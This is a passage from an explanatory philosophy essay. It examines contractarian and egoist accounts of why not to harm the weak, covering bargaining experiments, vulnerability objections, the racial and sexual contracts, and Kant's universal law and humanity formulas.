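Suppose there are 10 units to share, and that a fight would destroy 4 and leave each player with 3. Neither will agree to give the other everything, because 3 is better than nothing. If Moehler's principle gives each of them 5, it is the only one of the three options that both prefer to fighting. But this result depends on there being only three options. If the players could also agree to give Rowan 6 and Collins 4, neither would gain by departing from that division if he expected the other to follow it. The same is true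 of any division that gives each more than 3. Even with only three options, the players can still end up fighting. If each insists on having everything, Rowan gets nothing by giving way completely, and no more than 3 by switching to Moehler's principle alone.

Messina and Wiens conclude that Moehler's argument succeeds only with assumptions that go beyond ordinary self-interested rationality. They also reject the weaker claim that rational people would prefer his principle to Nash's solution.

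Moehler replies that he never meant to derive morality from rationality alone, and that Gauthier was misleading when he wrote as though this were the aim of the contractarian project. In Moehler's theory, assumptions about human nature, the situation people face and their overriding interest in peace narrow the choice to one principle. He argues that these assumptions are not moral in the traditional sense, so he has not assumed what he set out to prove. This seems right, but he takes the assumptions from Hobbes without trying to justify them, so he has no answer to an egoist who is secure in his strength or would rather risk a war than settle for 6.5 units instead of 7.5.

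### How people judge unequal bargains

An egoist deciding how hard to press a weaker neighbour should also consider what other people will think, since their disapproval can harm his interests. Psychologists have begun to test whether people object to unequal bargains.

Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, ran five experiments with 3,025 people in the United States. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose if they can't agree, so Sam is in the stronger position. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how morally appropriate it was for each man to refuse to climb down. Sam's refusal scored 59 on average and Frank's scored 32. Across seven such stories, refusals by the stronger party averaged 53 and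 refusals by the weaker party averaged 32. Making the weaker man's stake larger or smaller hardly changed the ratings.

The effect was smaller when the stronger party's advantage was a better alternative, such as another business partner. Refusals then averaged 41 for the stronger party and 32 for the weaker, and when one man only asked the other to do the job, the difference was under 3 points. Participants may also have thought that Frank should give in because he gets more out of it, without thinking about bargaining. The Psychologist quotes the researchers' conclusion that people who want to reduce inequality may have to resist some of their own moral intuitions.

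Le Pargneux and Cushman think their results are hard to reconcile with Gauthier's theory, because people in it bargain from a protected starting point. But Sam did nothing to worsen Frank's situation, so the Lockean proviso lets him use his advantage. A better test would be a story in which Sam had thrown the ring down the well himself. The experiments include no such story, so they don't test whether people would accept a bargain in which one party had gained better terms by harming the other.

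In *Hard bargains and even splits*, 6,304 people in nine countries chose what they thought was the morally best way to split a fixed amount. When both parties had to agree to the split, participants' answers closely followed bargaining power and favoured the party who was already better off. When one person was making a donation, the answers favoured equality or the worse-off party. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) found the same reversal in a smaller project, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*. People who want donations to help the poor seem willing to let the rich gain more from a negotiation.

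Results like these encouraged Levine, Chater and colleagues to propose, in *Resource-rational contractualism* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*), that many moral judgments are quick estimates of what people would agree to if they had time to negotiate. They concede that their theory has trouble with the case of a worker who accepts terrible pay and conditions because he has no better option. Both he and his employer gain from the deal, and Nash's solution predicts that it will favour the employer, but many people think something is wrong with it.

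Several commentators on the article pressed this point. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two bargains of the kind that Nash's theory recommends. More than 80% judged one immoral, and a plurality judged the other immoral. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that explaining judgments about unequal bargains requires standards of fairness beyond strategic self-interest. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, add that a full theory must address whether the existing distribution of wealth and power is just. In the farmers' case, that means asking how A came to have B's field.

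Public opinion therefore gives a strong bargainer some reason for restraint, but not a reliable one. Observers condemn some hard bargains and accept others, and because they tolerate people who merely have better alternatives, those people risk less by pressing their advantage. Levine and colleagues also leave coercion to future research, because their theory assumes that either party can walk away without interference, which B can't do while A holds his field.

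## Protection for those with nothing to offer and no power to threaten

The weaker farmer, B, usually got something out of bargaining over the two fields, because A wanted his labour or preferred a deal to a fight. Neither a newborn baby nor a man in the last stages of dementia can work or fight, and the man will not recover. If people keep a rule against harm for what they get in return, they have no reason to keep it towards someone who could never have helped or hurt them.

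Philosophers call this the exclusion or vulnerability objection to theories that base morality on mutual advantage. Allen Buchanan raised it in 1993, and Eva Kittay (1999) and Martha Nussbaum (2006) developed it, mainly on behalf of disabled people. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, points out that almost everyone can do something for somebody. Self-interested contractors care whether including someone brings them more benefit than burden.

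As Eggers explains in *Applied ethics* (2017), the contract is hypothetical, so we can ask what a baby would accept if it could understand the question. The objection is that nobody else would need the baby's agreement. Peter Stemmer, a German contractarian, holds that a being belongs to the moral community only if it has the power to do something that others want to secure or to prevent.

Hobbes accepted some of the consequences. He said that in the state of nature a mother may "either nourish, or expose" her newborn child. He left it to the sovereign to decide whether a severely deformed baby was a human being, and on Eggers's reading nothing in the laws of nature obliges the sovereign to decide that it was. Stemmer concludes that his morality doesn't protect animals, seriously disabled people or future generations, and protects children only in part. It also doesn't protect a conquered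 people if the conquerors have nothing to fear from them and can take what they want by force. Kittay adds that a contract of this kind will tend to undervalue the needs of people who look after dependants.

Gauthier tried to bring in future people by pointing out that generations overlap. Older people cooperate with younger people, who will cooperate with people not yet born, so the chain of cooperation continues into the distant future. This gives each generation some reason to look after things it hands directly to the next, such as a farm or a pension scheme. It gives the factory owner little reason to worry about his drums of solvent, because the people he deals with will be dead before the solvent contaminates the wells.

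Nicholas Southwood's impartiality objection (2010) would still apply even if every vulnerable group turned out to be useful to somebody. He argues that we owe certain duties to all human beings whatever their powers, and that a theory starting from each person's own advantage can't explain why. Gauthier's proviso excludes advantages gained by past harm, but people born stronger or cleverer could soon dominate the rest again.

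### Insurance against one's own weakness

A strong man may have a stroke, or live long enough to need help eating. He therefore has a reason to want a rule that protects helpless people.

*Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) describes how some British working-class communities insured themselves before the welfare state. When a worker fell ill, his workmates took up a collection. In Sugden's model, one randomly chosen worker is ill in each round and the others decide whether to pay. Anyone who fails to pay for a colleague in good standing loses his own good standing, and gets nothing if he falls ill before he has made up for it. If the group is likely enough to stay together, each worker does best by paying.

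Peter Vanderschraaf extends this idea in his book *Strategic Justice*. In each round of his game, a provider produces something and decides how much of it to share with a partner. Active partners can punish a stingy offer by destroying the goods, but inactive partners can do nothing. Everyone is inactive some of the time, and a few people may be inactive all their lives. Vanderschraaf shows that self-interested players can sustain a rule of sharing equally with everybody, because players who refuse to share with an inactive partner lose their own share later. Even a player whose partners are always inactive when he is the provider does better under this rule than under one that requires sharing only with active partners, as long as he is inactive himself more than about 29% of the time.

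Eriksson replies that this compares the wrong rules. Suppose a scheme has a hundred members, each equally likely to be among the ten who are ill in any month. Caring for an ill member requires contributions of 1 unit a month, split among the ninety healthy members, and is worth 5 units to the person who receives it. On average a member contributes 0.1 a month and receives care worth 0.5, so he gains 0.4. Now add five people who have been severely disabled since birth and will always need care. An ordinary member now contributes 0.15 on average and gains 0.35. He is still far better off than with no scheme, but he would gain more if the scheme excluded the five.

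People can usually tell permanent disability from temporary illness. If they couldn't, an egoist would have to choose between covering everyone and covering nobody, and he would cover everyone. In 2005, Lawrence Becker proposed a social insurance scheme that would give a dignified standard of care to anyone who needs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the scheme works only if people agree to equal premiums before they know their own condition, and that a contractarian can't easily justify asking healthy adults to bargain as though they didn't know they were healthy.

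A rule against robbing helpless people works in the same way. The strong give up what they could have stolen but are safer if they become helpless themselves. This gives them a reason to protect stroke patients and people with dementia. But an exception for people disabled from birth would not make a healthy adult any less safe, since he knows he wasn't born disabled. The same is true of exceptions for pigs and for a people his country has enslaved, since he knows he won't become one of them.

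Vanderschraaf's players punish anyone who neglects an inactive partner, but Eriksson points out that suitable punishments can sustain almost any behaviour, much as the folk theorem implies. Self-interested players have no reason to set up punishments that leave all the productive players worse off. *Strategic Justice* therefore answers only part of the objection. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the charge that such a theory can never protect the vulnerable, which one example is enough to refute, from the charge that it doesn't guarantee their protection. Vanderschraaf's game is such an example, but it doesn't guarantee protection.

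Sugden thinks the rule could spread without anyone calculating. People used to a rule that everyone who isn't ill should pay can easily come to read it as also excusing those who can't pay. Once they do, and expect one another to act on it, each has a self-interested reason to follow it. So an egoist living among people with such a rule should usually keep it. But he would have had no reason to propose it, and if the others were thinking of dropping it, he should vote to drop it too.

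### Alliances of the weak

Hobbes argued that weak people can become dangerous by joining together, and such alliances have often worked. Serfs and factory workers have won concessions together that none of them could have won alone. When a group can strike or revolt, an egoist on the other side ought to consider the losses that could follow from leaving its members unprotected.

A strong opponent can divide an alliance. Suppose a dozen families on a hill threaten to burn the barns of farmers in the valley unless the farmers stop robbing them. The farmers can offer four of the families safety and grazing land in return for informing on the other eight. Unless the four expect to be the next victims, accepting is in their interest, and it leaves the other eight weaker than before.

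Those at the centre of the exclusion objection can't form alliances, because babies, people with advanced dementia and most animals can't plan together. Hobbes remarked that a lion or a bear may be stronger than one man, but that the "Leaguing and Societies of men" are stronger than any beast.

Others can form an alliance to protect those who cannot bargain for themselves. Eggers suggests that people who care about children or animals might agree on protective rules and, if there were enough of them, enforce the rules against everyone else. An egoist who cared about neither would then have reason to obey, because he would suffer if he didn't. This is roughly how laws against cruelty to animals work now. However, the alliance has to start with people who already care, and self-interest gives nobody a reason to start caring.

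### The gains from including disabled people

Becker also argued that most disabled people contribute already, or would if others made it possible, so a society that shuts them out wastes what they could produce. A woman who uses a wheelchair can't work in an office up a flight of stairs, but with a ramp or a lift she may do the job as well as anybody. Eriksson gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who made great contributions to physics despite a severe physical disability.

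This is a good answer to anyone who imagines that disabled people have nothing to offer, but it makes their inclusion depend on whether the benefit to others exceeds the cost. A self-interested employer should build a £1,000 ramp if it lets a bookkeeper earn the firm an extra £300 a year for ten years, but not if she would bring in only £50 a year. Some people need more care and equipment than they could ever repay, and because they can't threaten anyone either, self-interest gives others no reason to pay for it.

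A rule against harm requires much less than providing a ramp, since people can keep it by leaving one another alone. Sisson and DeNicolo proposed in 2014 that people should count as contributing to society if they leave others to pursue their own lives in peace. By this definition almost everybody contributes, including people too ill to get out of bed. Eriksson objects that self-interested people won't give anything in return for restraint from someone who couldn't hurt them, such as a man who can't lift his arms, because they gain nothing from it.

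### Trust

Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, blame the exclusion on the idea that a social contract is a bargain, and instead think of contracting as a way of building trust. People who can't bargain can still trust others, as young children and most people with severe cognitive disabilities can. Their trust can benefit everyone else, because how someone treats people who can neither reward nor punish him is good evidence of whether he is reliable. A person who treats them decently earns the confidence of third parties, who then cooperate with him. Silvers and Francis call this indirect reciprocity.

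They extend the argument to animals that have learned to trust human beings. In their example, a man whips his malnourished carthorse after it has fallen, and others would avoid doing business with him. The argument doesn't cover wild animals or people in deep comas, who can't trust anyone. By its logic, eating our own pets is the clearest injustice in eating animals.

Eriksson doubts that disabled people add enough trust to repay the cost of supporting them, since anybody can be trusting and some disabled people, like some other people, are not. But an egoist can use the point about the carthorse even if disabled people aren't trusting. Shane Courtland, a defender of Hobbes, argues that the strong will refuse to deal with people who lack goodwill towards the weak. Few of us would invite someone to stay the night after watching him torment a cat, and Courtland cites evidence that violence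 towards animals goes with violence towards people.

How much protection this gives depends on how strongly cruelty indicates dishonesty, which varies from place to place. Suppose one person in ten is a cheat. If a fifth of cheats whip their horses and only one honest person in a hundred does, a man who whips his horse has about a 69% chance of being a cheat, and it is prudent to avoid him. In a town where nine cheats in ten and eight honest people in ten whip their horses, the chance is about 11%, hardly more than for a man chosen at random. So the argument supports protection for victims whom most people already treat well. Where almost everyone abuses a group, abusing its members is almost no evidence of whether a man pays his debts. The argument doesn't help the solicitor's clients either, because nobody saw what he did to them.

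Silvers and Francis would not rest the case on reputation alone, because they think building trust moves people from purely self-interested reasons towards concern for others. They may well be right, and this may be a better account of justice than the bargaining model, but people who have changed in this way are no longer egoists.

### Someone who cares about the victim

In Andrew Cohen's example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts that his dog, Rosko, has moral standing. Jane wants Bob's cooperation, so she agrees. Cohen says that if she then hurts Rosko, she wrongs both Bob and Rosko. Other contractarians make similar arguments about children. Christopher Morris considers the possibility that people will refuse to cooperate with anyone who denies standing to those they care about. G. R. Grice argued in 1967 that children under ten have no fundamental rights of their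 own, because they have too little bargaining power, but that rules will protect them because adults care about them.

Stemmer is less confident, because he thinks the contract can include only interests that everybody has. Everybody wants the next generation to be able to take over the work of the present one, but that supports only an imperfect protection for children, well short of a general ban on hurting or killing them. Eggers answers that people often strike deals because their interests differ. If I want my neighbour's cherries and he wants my pears, we can trade. Similarly, someone with no interest in children can accept a rule protecting them in return for something he wants.

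This seems right, but it leaves open what the man owes and to whom. If Jane scratches Bob's car, she wrongs Bob, not the car. Bob can forgive the damage or accept money for it, and then nobody has a complaint. Moral standing gives a victim a complaint that nobody else can settle. Bob can release Jane from her duty not to kick Rosko if she owes that duty to Bob, but not if she owes it to Rosko.

Cohen thinks Bob and Jane can create a duty to the dog Rosko by agreeing that there is one. But if Jane is an egoist, she agreed in order to get Bob's cooperation. When Bob dies or loses interest in Rosko, she has no reason to spare the dog unless somebody else would mind. One of Gauthier's constrained maximizers might still keep her word, but she would be keeping a promise to Bob, not to Rosko.

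Bob himself is another danger to Rosko. Nothing in the agreement stops him from kicking his own dog, and if his wishes are the source of Rosko's protection, it is hard to see who would object. Likewise, a child may most need protection from their parents. Eriksson notices the same problem for disabled adults who depend on making a carer feel loved. They could lose everything by displeasing the carer, who can mistreat them without losing anything.

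People whom no powerful person loves pose a further difficulty. Most severely disabled children have parents who would fight for them. After the parents die, some of these children will have partners or friends who would do the same, but others will have nobody. The solicitor's clients had no relatives to ask questions on their behalf.

A defender can reply that many people care about strangers and would insist on rules protecting even a person they had never heard of. Many people do care, and their concern is the best hope for anyone without friends. But Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, points out that they must care enough to give up the benefits of dealing with anyone who rejects the rule. Julia Tanner adds that contractors may choose to protect only the kinds of animals they like, and only when this doesn't interfere with their other interests.

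Such conditions can also do harm. If Bob can refuse to deal with Jane unless she protects his dog, a landowner can refuse to deal with her unless she shuns a family he hates. Contractarians who let concern for others shape the bargain need a reason to exclude hatred. If that reason appeals to the victim's interests, it already gives the victim moral standing.

### Contracts among the strong

Carole Pateman's *The Sexual Contract* and Charles Mills's *The Racial Contract* (1997) describe societies in which the strong agreed on how to rule other people. Pateman argues that social contract theory conceals an implicit agreement among men to dominate women. Mills argues that white people made a partly explicit but mostly implicit agreement to maintain white supremacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under both agreements the members of the dominant group value their own lives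 more highly, keep political power from the others, and learn to think of themselves as intellectually superior.

Mills and Pateman use these accounts to explain and condemn what happened. But the accounts also raise a problem for anyone who justifies rules by their advantage to those who agree to them. If the racial contract served the interests of the people who made it, a contractarian seems to have no grounds for condemning it except that its victims weren't included.

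Contractarians reply that such agreements are irrational. Women and non-white people can benefit others as much as anyone else can, so a group that excludes them gives up valuable cooperation. Gauthier thought his theory helped feminists for this reason. It condemns relationships that aren't mutually advantageous, including those in which one party accepts terms out of affection that she would otherwise find too burdensome.

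This reply has some force, because people who convince themselves that half the population can't do skilled work will lose the doctors and engineers they could have had. But dominant groups still got the labour of the people they dominated, by forcing them to work. Suppose two people who cooperate freely produce 10 units and get 5 each. If one enslaves the other, fear and resentment cut their production to 8. Keeping the slave alive takes 1.5 units, and guarding him takes 1. The master is left with 5.5, more than he would get from a fair partnership. If production fell to 7, he would get only 4.5, and slavery would be a mistake. So whether domination is irrational depends on the figures, which may be better for an individual master than for his society as a whole.

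The agreement among the masters also makes guarding cheaper for each of them, because they share the cost of patrols, return one another's runaways and punish anyone who teaches a slave to read. This requires them to trust one another and keep their promises, as Gauthier's constrained maximizers do.

Pateman thinks contract theory essentially permits domination, but Mills wants to keep it, begin with the injustices that actually exist, and ask how people should remove them. His version is Kantian because it assumes from the start that everyone is morally equal, instead of deriving that equality from anyone's interests.

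### Accepting the exclusion

Gauthier accepts much of what his critics say. In *Morals by Agreement* he writes that animals, the unborn and people born severely disabled "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". When a theory conflicts with our moral convictions, either may be wrong, and Gauthier doesn't trust the convictions. Cook thinks the neglect of severely disabled people and of the world's poor may vindicate Gauthier's honesty, because people often behave as if they owed nothing to those who can give nothing back. But neglect is poor evidence about duties, just as people's neglect of their own health doesn't show that they have no reason to look after it.

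Jan Narveson reached a similar view of animals in 1977. He argued that an agreement gives rights only to beings that stand to gain from it and can keep it. Animals can't keep agreements with us, and we have little to gain from not killing them. He thought the rules would protect babies and people with severe mental disabilities, because adults care about their own children and might lose their own faculties. These are the arguments from affection and insurance, so the rules protect only those whom these arguments cover.

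Some contractarians make the conclusion easier to accept by saying that justice is only one part of morality. Morris, in *Justice, Reasons, and Moral Standing*, presents mutual advantage as an account of the virtue of justice, so someone who tortures a cat may be cruel without being unjust. Sugden defends a version of this view that he finds in Hume's *Treatise*. Hume held that a father has a duty to care for his children and a rich man a duty to share with people in desperate need. These are not duties of justice, because they grow out of natural sympathy rather than conventions, but Sugden thinks they bind just as strictly. He suggests that Hume may have had in mind the British parishes of the time, which were legally obliged to support the destitute.

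This may be the best position for a contractarian. The strict duties protect everyone, and only the label "justice" is limited to the smaller group. But the position depends on a source of duty other than mutual advantage, which ethical egoism lacks, as the case of Hume's powerless creatures showed.

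## Kant on universal law and on the reason for not harming

Hume traced our duties to the powerless to natural sympathy. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork* in English, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant looked for a source of duty that depends on neither sympathy nor advantage. People differ in how much they feel for others and in what would benefit them, but Kant thought a moral law must bind every rational being in the same way.

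Kant distinguishes hypothetical imperatives, which hold only for people who have a certain purpose, from categorical imperatives, which hold whatever a person wants. He remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally valuable as instructions. Advice about one's own happiness is hypothetical too. Everybody wants to be happy, but the advice holds only where following it would make the person happier. "Leave your neighbours alone, or they will turn on you" gives a man no reason to leave them alone if they can't hurt him.

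Kant argues that a command with no purpose attached can't direct anyone towards a particular result, so it can require only that people act on maxims they can also will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle behind an act, such as "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, although I know I can't." To test this maxim, the borrower imagines a world in which everyone in his position acts this way, as reliably as if by a law of nature, and asks whether he can will that world and his own loan together.

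### The false promise and the refusal to help

A man who borrows money on a false promise to repay can't will that everyone do the same. If everyone did, lenders would laugh at any promise to repay, and he wouldn't get his loan. His plan works only while most people don't follow it. Kant thinks that people who break a duty want the opposite of their maxim to remain a law for everyone, with an exception for themselves, just this once.

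Kant's universal law test applies to the shopkeeper who pays for a police force and still robs a customer. Kant can ask him "What if everybody did that?" without predicting that everybody will. He is asking whether the shopkeeper depends on other people obeying a rule that he is breaking himself.

Kant separates this from the egoist's question, "What will happen to me if I do this?" He admits that a lie may be prudent, but it may also ruin the liar's credit. Since nobody can foresee all the consequences, the safest policy may be never to make a promise one doesn't mean to keep. Kavka gave egoists much the same advice two centuries later. Kant objects that this policy rests on fear of consequences, and that breaking it "may often be very advantageous". The egoist's question is also harder to answer. The borrower needs to know how good the lender's memory is, who his friends are, and whether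 he himself will still be in town next year. None of this affects whether he can will that everybody lie as he does, and Kant thinks someone with no experience of the world could work that out.

Kant's other example of a duty to other people concerns a prosperous man who sees others in misery and thinks it is none of his business. He takes nothing from them but won't help them. Kant allows that the human race could survive if everyone behaved like this, and might even do better than in a society where people praise kindness and cheat when they can. Universal indifference is therefore conceivable, unlike universal false promising. But Kant says the man can't will it, because he might often need other people's help and his own law would have removed any hope of getting it.

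Under Kant's test, violence is more like the refusal to help than the false promise. A killer, unlike a liar, doesn't need his victim's trust, and we can conceive of a world in which people attack whenever it suits them, as in Hobbes's state of nature. Christine Korsgaard, an American Kant scholar, drew attention to this difficulty in 1985. If the test condemns a man who kills for gain, it must be because he can't will a world in which others may kill him on the same terms.

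### Why "do not do to others" is not enough

Hobbes summed up his laws of nature in the rule that nobody should do to another what he would not want done to himself. Kant denies in a footnote that this rule could be the basis of duty, though his own test can sound like it. The rule leaves out duties to oneself. It also leaves out the duty to help others, because many people would gladly go without help if that excused them from giving any. It can't even support the strict duties people owe one another, because a criminal could use it to object to his sentence on the ground that the judge wouldn't want to go to prison either.

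The problem in the last two cases is that the rule depends on what a person happens to want for himself. If his wants are unusual, or he is strong enough not to mind what others do, the rule allows him to do more. Kant thinks the rule is valid only as a consequence of his own principle, and even then with several limitations.

Kant's remark about help causes a problem for his case against the prosperous man, though, because that case depends on people being unable to will a world without help. If many people would gladly accept such a world, it is not obvious why they can't will it.

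### Secrecy and strength

Secrecy makes little difference to Kant's test. The shepherd who finds the ring of Gyges must still ask whether he can will that everyone with such a ring should kill and take what they like, and being invisible doesn't help him answer. The solicitor who robbed three confused clients fares even worse on the test. If every solicitor robbed clients who were too confused to notice, people would stop trusting solicitors with their savings before reaching old age, so he would have nobody to rob.

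He might try a narrower maxim: "I will rob a confused client when I am confident that few other solicitors do it." The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought Kant's principle has to allow some maxims of this kind. If everyone chose celibacy, the human race would die out, yet nobody thinks a celibate does wrong, because we know that most people won't copy him. Sidgwick accepted only that an act right for one person must be right for a whole class of people, and he saw no reason why the class shouldn't be "those who believe the act will remain exceptional".

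A clause that limits an action to times when few others do the same suits celibacy better than robbery. A world in which people choose celibacy only while enough others have children is stable, and nobody has a complaint. If clients knew that every solicitor would rob them as long as robbery was rare, they wouldn't trust any solicitor. But this answer protects only people whose trust the wrongdoer needs. It doesn't rule out a poisoner's resolution to kill only while poisoning is rare, so we still have to ask whether he can will that others may poison him.

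Differences in strength raise a harder problem, which Sidgwick uses to object to Kant's argument about helping others. He grants that anyone in distress would want help. But a strong man who considers his chances beforehand may reasonably judge that he and others like him would gain more from general selfishness. Suppose that in each rescue the rescuer loses 1 unit and the person rescued gains 20. Someone who expects to need rescue five times in his life, and to rescue others five times, gains 95 from a general practice of helping. A strong man who expects to need rescue once and to rescue others thirty times loses 10.

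The same reasoning applies to harm. A man who gets 4 a round from open hostility and 3 from mutual restraint does better in a world where everyone attacks at will. The Athenian envoys at Melos come close to saying this in Thucydides' dialogue, where they claim that gods and men rule wherever they can, that Athens did not make this law, and that the Melians would do the same with the same power. They also accept the risk that Athens might one day fall. If the test is only which general practice a person would prefer, the envoys pass it.

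Kant's defenders answer that it doesn't ask this. In the *Groundwork* he describes a "kingdom of ends", an ideal community in which rational beings live under laws that each of them could have made. Only a being with no wants and unlimited power could belong to it without being subject to anyone else's will. The strong man sleeps, falls ill and grows old, so he is not such a being. Barbara Herman developed this reply in 1984, arguing that any human agent has some aims he can't give up while he remains an agent, and that he can never be sure of achieving them without help. Since anyone who wills an end must will the means it requires, he can't consistently will that nobody should ever help him.

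This is a good answer to a man who imagines he will never need anybody, but Sidgwick's strong man knows that he might, and has decided that the risk is worth taking. Even if he cares only about staying alive, he may be safer in a world without rescues. If each rescue he attempts carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, thirty rescues carry a risk of about 3%, so he should prefer that world if his chance of dying for lack of a rescue is only 2%. Kant can partly answer this example, since he treats helping as a looser duty than keeping promises, and it need not require thirty dangerous rescues. But the objection still applies to the duty not to rob, which requires a strong man to give up everything he could safely take.

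The reply therefore needs a reason why a strong egoist should not be allowed to take his strength into account. Kant gives one when he says that the laws of the kingdom of ends abstract from the personal differences between rational beings. A law for finite rational beings in general has to suit the needs they all share, and only some of them are strong. The egoist will ask why he should ignore the advantage that makes robbery worthwhile, and Kant's answer is that the people he would rob matter as much as he does.

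### Persons as ends

In a second version of his principle, Kant says to treat humanity, in yourself or in anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. People use one another as means all the time. Someone who buys bread uses the baker, but the baker wants the sale too. A man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it uses the lender in a way the lender could not agree to, because the plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it. Kant thinks the wrong is even plainer in attacks on people's freedom and property.

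The Athenian envoys fail on this version, whatever world they would prefer, because the Melians refused to pay tribute and nobody supposes that the women and children agreed to slavery. The hill families who have nothing the valley needs are ends in themselves as much as the valley farmers are. Kant holds that things with a price, such as skill and hard work, can be exchanged for an equivalent, while a person has dignity and no equivalent. Big had less reason to keep Little alive when Little could give him less, but on Kant's view Little's usefulness never had any bearing on whether Big was permitted to burn him.

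Kant's protection also has limits. He says that beings without reason have only a relative value, as means, and calls them things. Taken at face value, this leaves out animals and seems to leave out newborn babies and people in the last stages of dementia. Many Kantians include these babies and adults because they belong to a rational species, or because they will have or once had the power to reason. It is not clear that either argument follows from Kant's principle, and animals would need a different one. Kant does protect everyone who can reason but can't fight back, including the Melians, the hill families and Hume's imaginary species of weaker rational creatures.

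Kant argues that each person necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself. Every other rational being does the same on the same rational ground, so the principle holds for all of them. The egoist accepts that each person is important to himself but denies that this makes other people important to the egoist. Kant calls this step a postulate and promises to justify it in the final part of the book. Later philosophers have tried to justify it from the egoist's own commitments.

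### The honest shopkeeper and the beaten man

Even if self-interest forbade every act that the ordinary rule against harm forbids, Kant would object to deriving the rule from self-interest because of the reason this gives for not harming others.

Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. Where there is plenty of trade, a prudent dealer does this for his own advantage, and Kant says he then acts neither from duty nor from any fondness for his customers. If he moved to a harbour where each sailor bought from him once and then left, he would lose his reason for honesty, although the sailors would have the same claim to a fair price. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (Allen Wood's translation), Kant calls this kind of agreement with the moral law "only contingent and precarious". He adds that such motives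 lead people to break the law more often than to keep it. That is probably an exaggeration, given how often reputation and the courts make honesty profitable, but the shopkeeper's honesty would still depend on his circumstances even if it lasted all his life.

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard made a related charge in his 1912 article "Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?" When someone asks why he should do his duty, philosophers since Plato have often tried to show that doing it would be good for him. Prichard thought that even a successful proof of this would only make the person want to do the act, without showing that he ought to. A woman who has borrowed a thousand pounds from a friend ought to repay it because she borrowed it, and her obligation is no greater if she learns that repaying it would also make her happier.

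Prichard thought that anyone who doubts such a duty should look closely at a particular case until he sees it. An ethical egoist can do this and still report that he sees no duty except to pursue his own good, and Prichard has no further argument. So the charge doesn't refute egoism, but it does put a burden on anyone who claims to have derived the ordinary rule against harm from self-interest, because most people who accept that rule think the reason for it lies in the victim.

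Nicholas Southwood, who also objected that contractarians can't account for duties to the powerless, calls this the normativity objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a contractarian who wrongs someone has no reason to feel guilt or remorse, and can at most be angry with himself for having acted irrationally.

Carlsmith imagines a bored egoist who finds a homeless man asleep in an alley, beats him up for fun and gets away with it. To set aside the question of exclusion, Carlsmith assumes that the man is entitled to the full protection of Gauthier's agreement. On Gauthier's theory, the attacker has made the same kind of mistake as someone who fails to save enough for retirement. The victim's pain matters only because he would have insisted on a rule against beatings, and because people who can't be trusted to keep the rule lose the benefits of cooperation. We also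 respond to the attack differently from how we respond to imprudence. If a sick man relies on a homeopath and refuses chemotherapy, his friends may be exasperated, but they don't blame him as they would blame the attacker.

Carlsmith adds that on this theory it doesn't matter whether the other party can suffer. Suppose something with no consciousness were a useful partner and strongly preferred that nobody bring sweets into a certain patch of desert. Gauthier's reasons for leaving the sweets at home would be of the same type as his reasons for not beating the man in the alley.

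### What contractarians can say about reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two quick replies. One is that Gauthier's theory does take account of other people's concerns, through the Lockean proviso and the bargain. This is true, but those concerns enter as the terms on which others will cooperate. A burglar also considers what householders want when he works out which of them have probably bought an alarm.

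The other reply is that Kant faces the same objection, because he too seems to find the motive for acting morally in the agent's own rational will. The objection does apply to the universal law test taken alone. If the attacker is told only that he can't will his maxim as a law for everyone, the explanation again leaves out the man in the alley. Kant also denies moral worth to someone who helps others because he enjoys making them happy, so he can't be asking for more warmth than Gauthier does. But the second version of Kant's principle is directly about the victim. The attacker treated a person as a thing to amuse himself with, and Kant says that other people's purposes should, as far as possible, be my purposes too.

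Gauthier replies at the end of *Morals by Agreement*, where he describes the "liberal individual". In his account, someone who lives for years under fair and beneficial arrangements comes to care about the people he shares them with, especially when they do something together that none of them could do alone, such as playing in an orchestra. His reasons for staying in an arrangement can differ from his reasons for entering it. For example, a man might marry for money, come to love his wife, and nurse her through an illness for her sake rather than for the money.

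Many people do seem to grow fond of those they cooperate with, and this answers part of the complaint about cold calculation. It would also help answer Jean Hampton, who thought that morality should never demand unlimited self-sacrifice, and who doubted that people who valued others only for the benefits of cooperation would manage to keep their agreements. But the affection extends only as far as the cooperation does. A cellist may come to love the rest of the orchestra without caring about a stranger asleep in the alley behind the hall. And if she one day asks whether she would be better off caring less, she would have to decide by her own advantage under Gauthier's theory, unless she has by then stopped treating it as the final test.

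Carlsmith once thought the wrong-reason objection close to decisive but has since softened. Many philosophers hold that a person's reasons depend entirely on what he cares about. If they are right, the usual alternative to Gauthier is to say that we should spare the homeless man because we care about him, which gives no reason to an attacker who doesn't. Gauthier at least tries to show that attacker that he has gone wrong. This is a real advantage if Gauthier's argument succeeds, but neither account gives a reason to an attacker who doesn't care about the man and was never at risk of exclusion.

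### Rawls and Scanlon

Other philosophers keep the idea of an agreement but build Kant's respect for persons into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view contractualism, to distinguish it from the contractarianism of Hobbes and Gauthier. Contractualists hold that moral rules are the ones people can justify to each person who has to live under them. The parties aren't simply trying to get the most for themselves.

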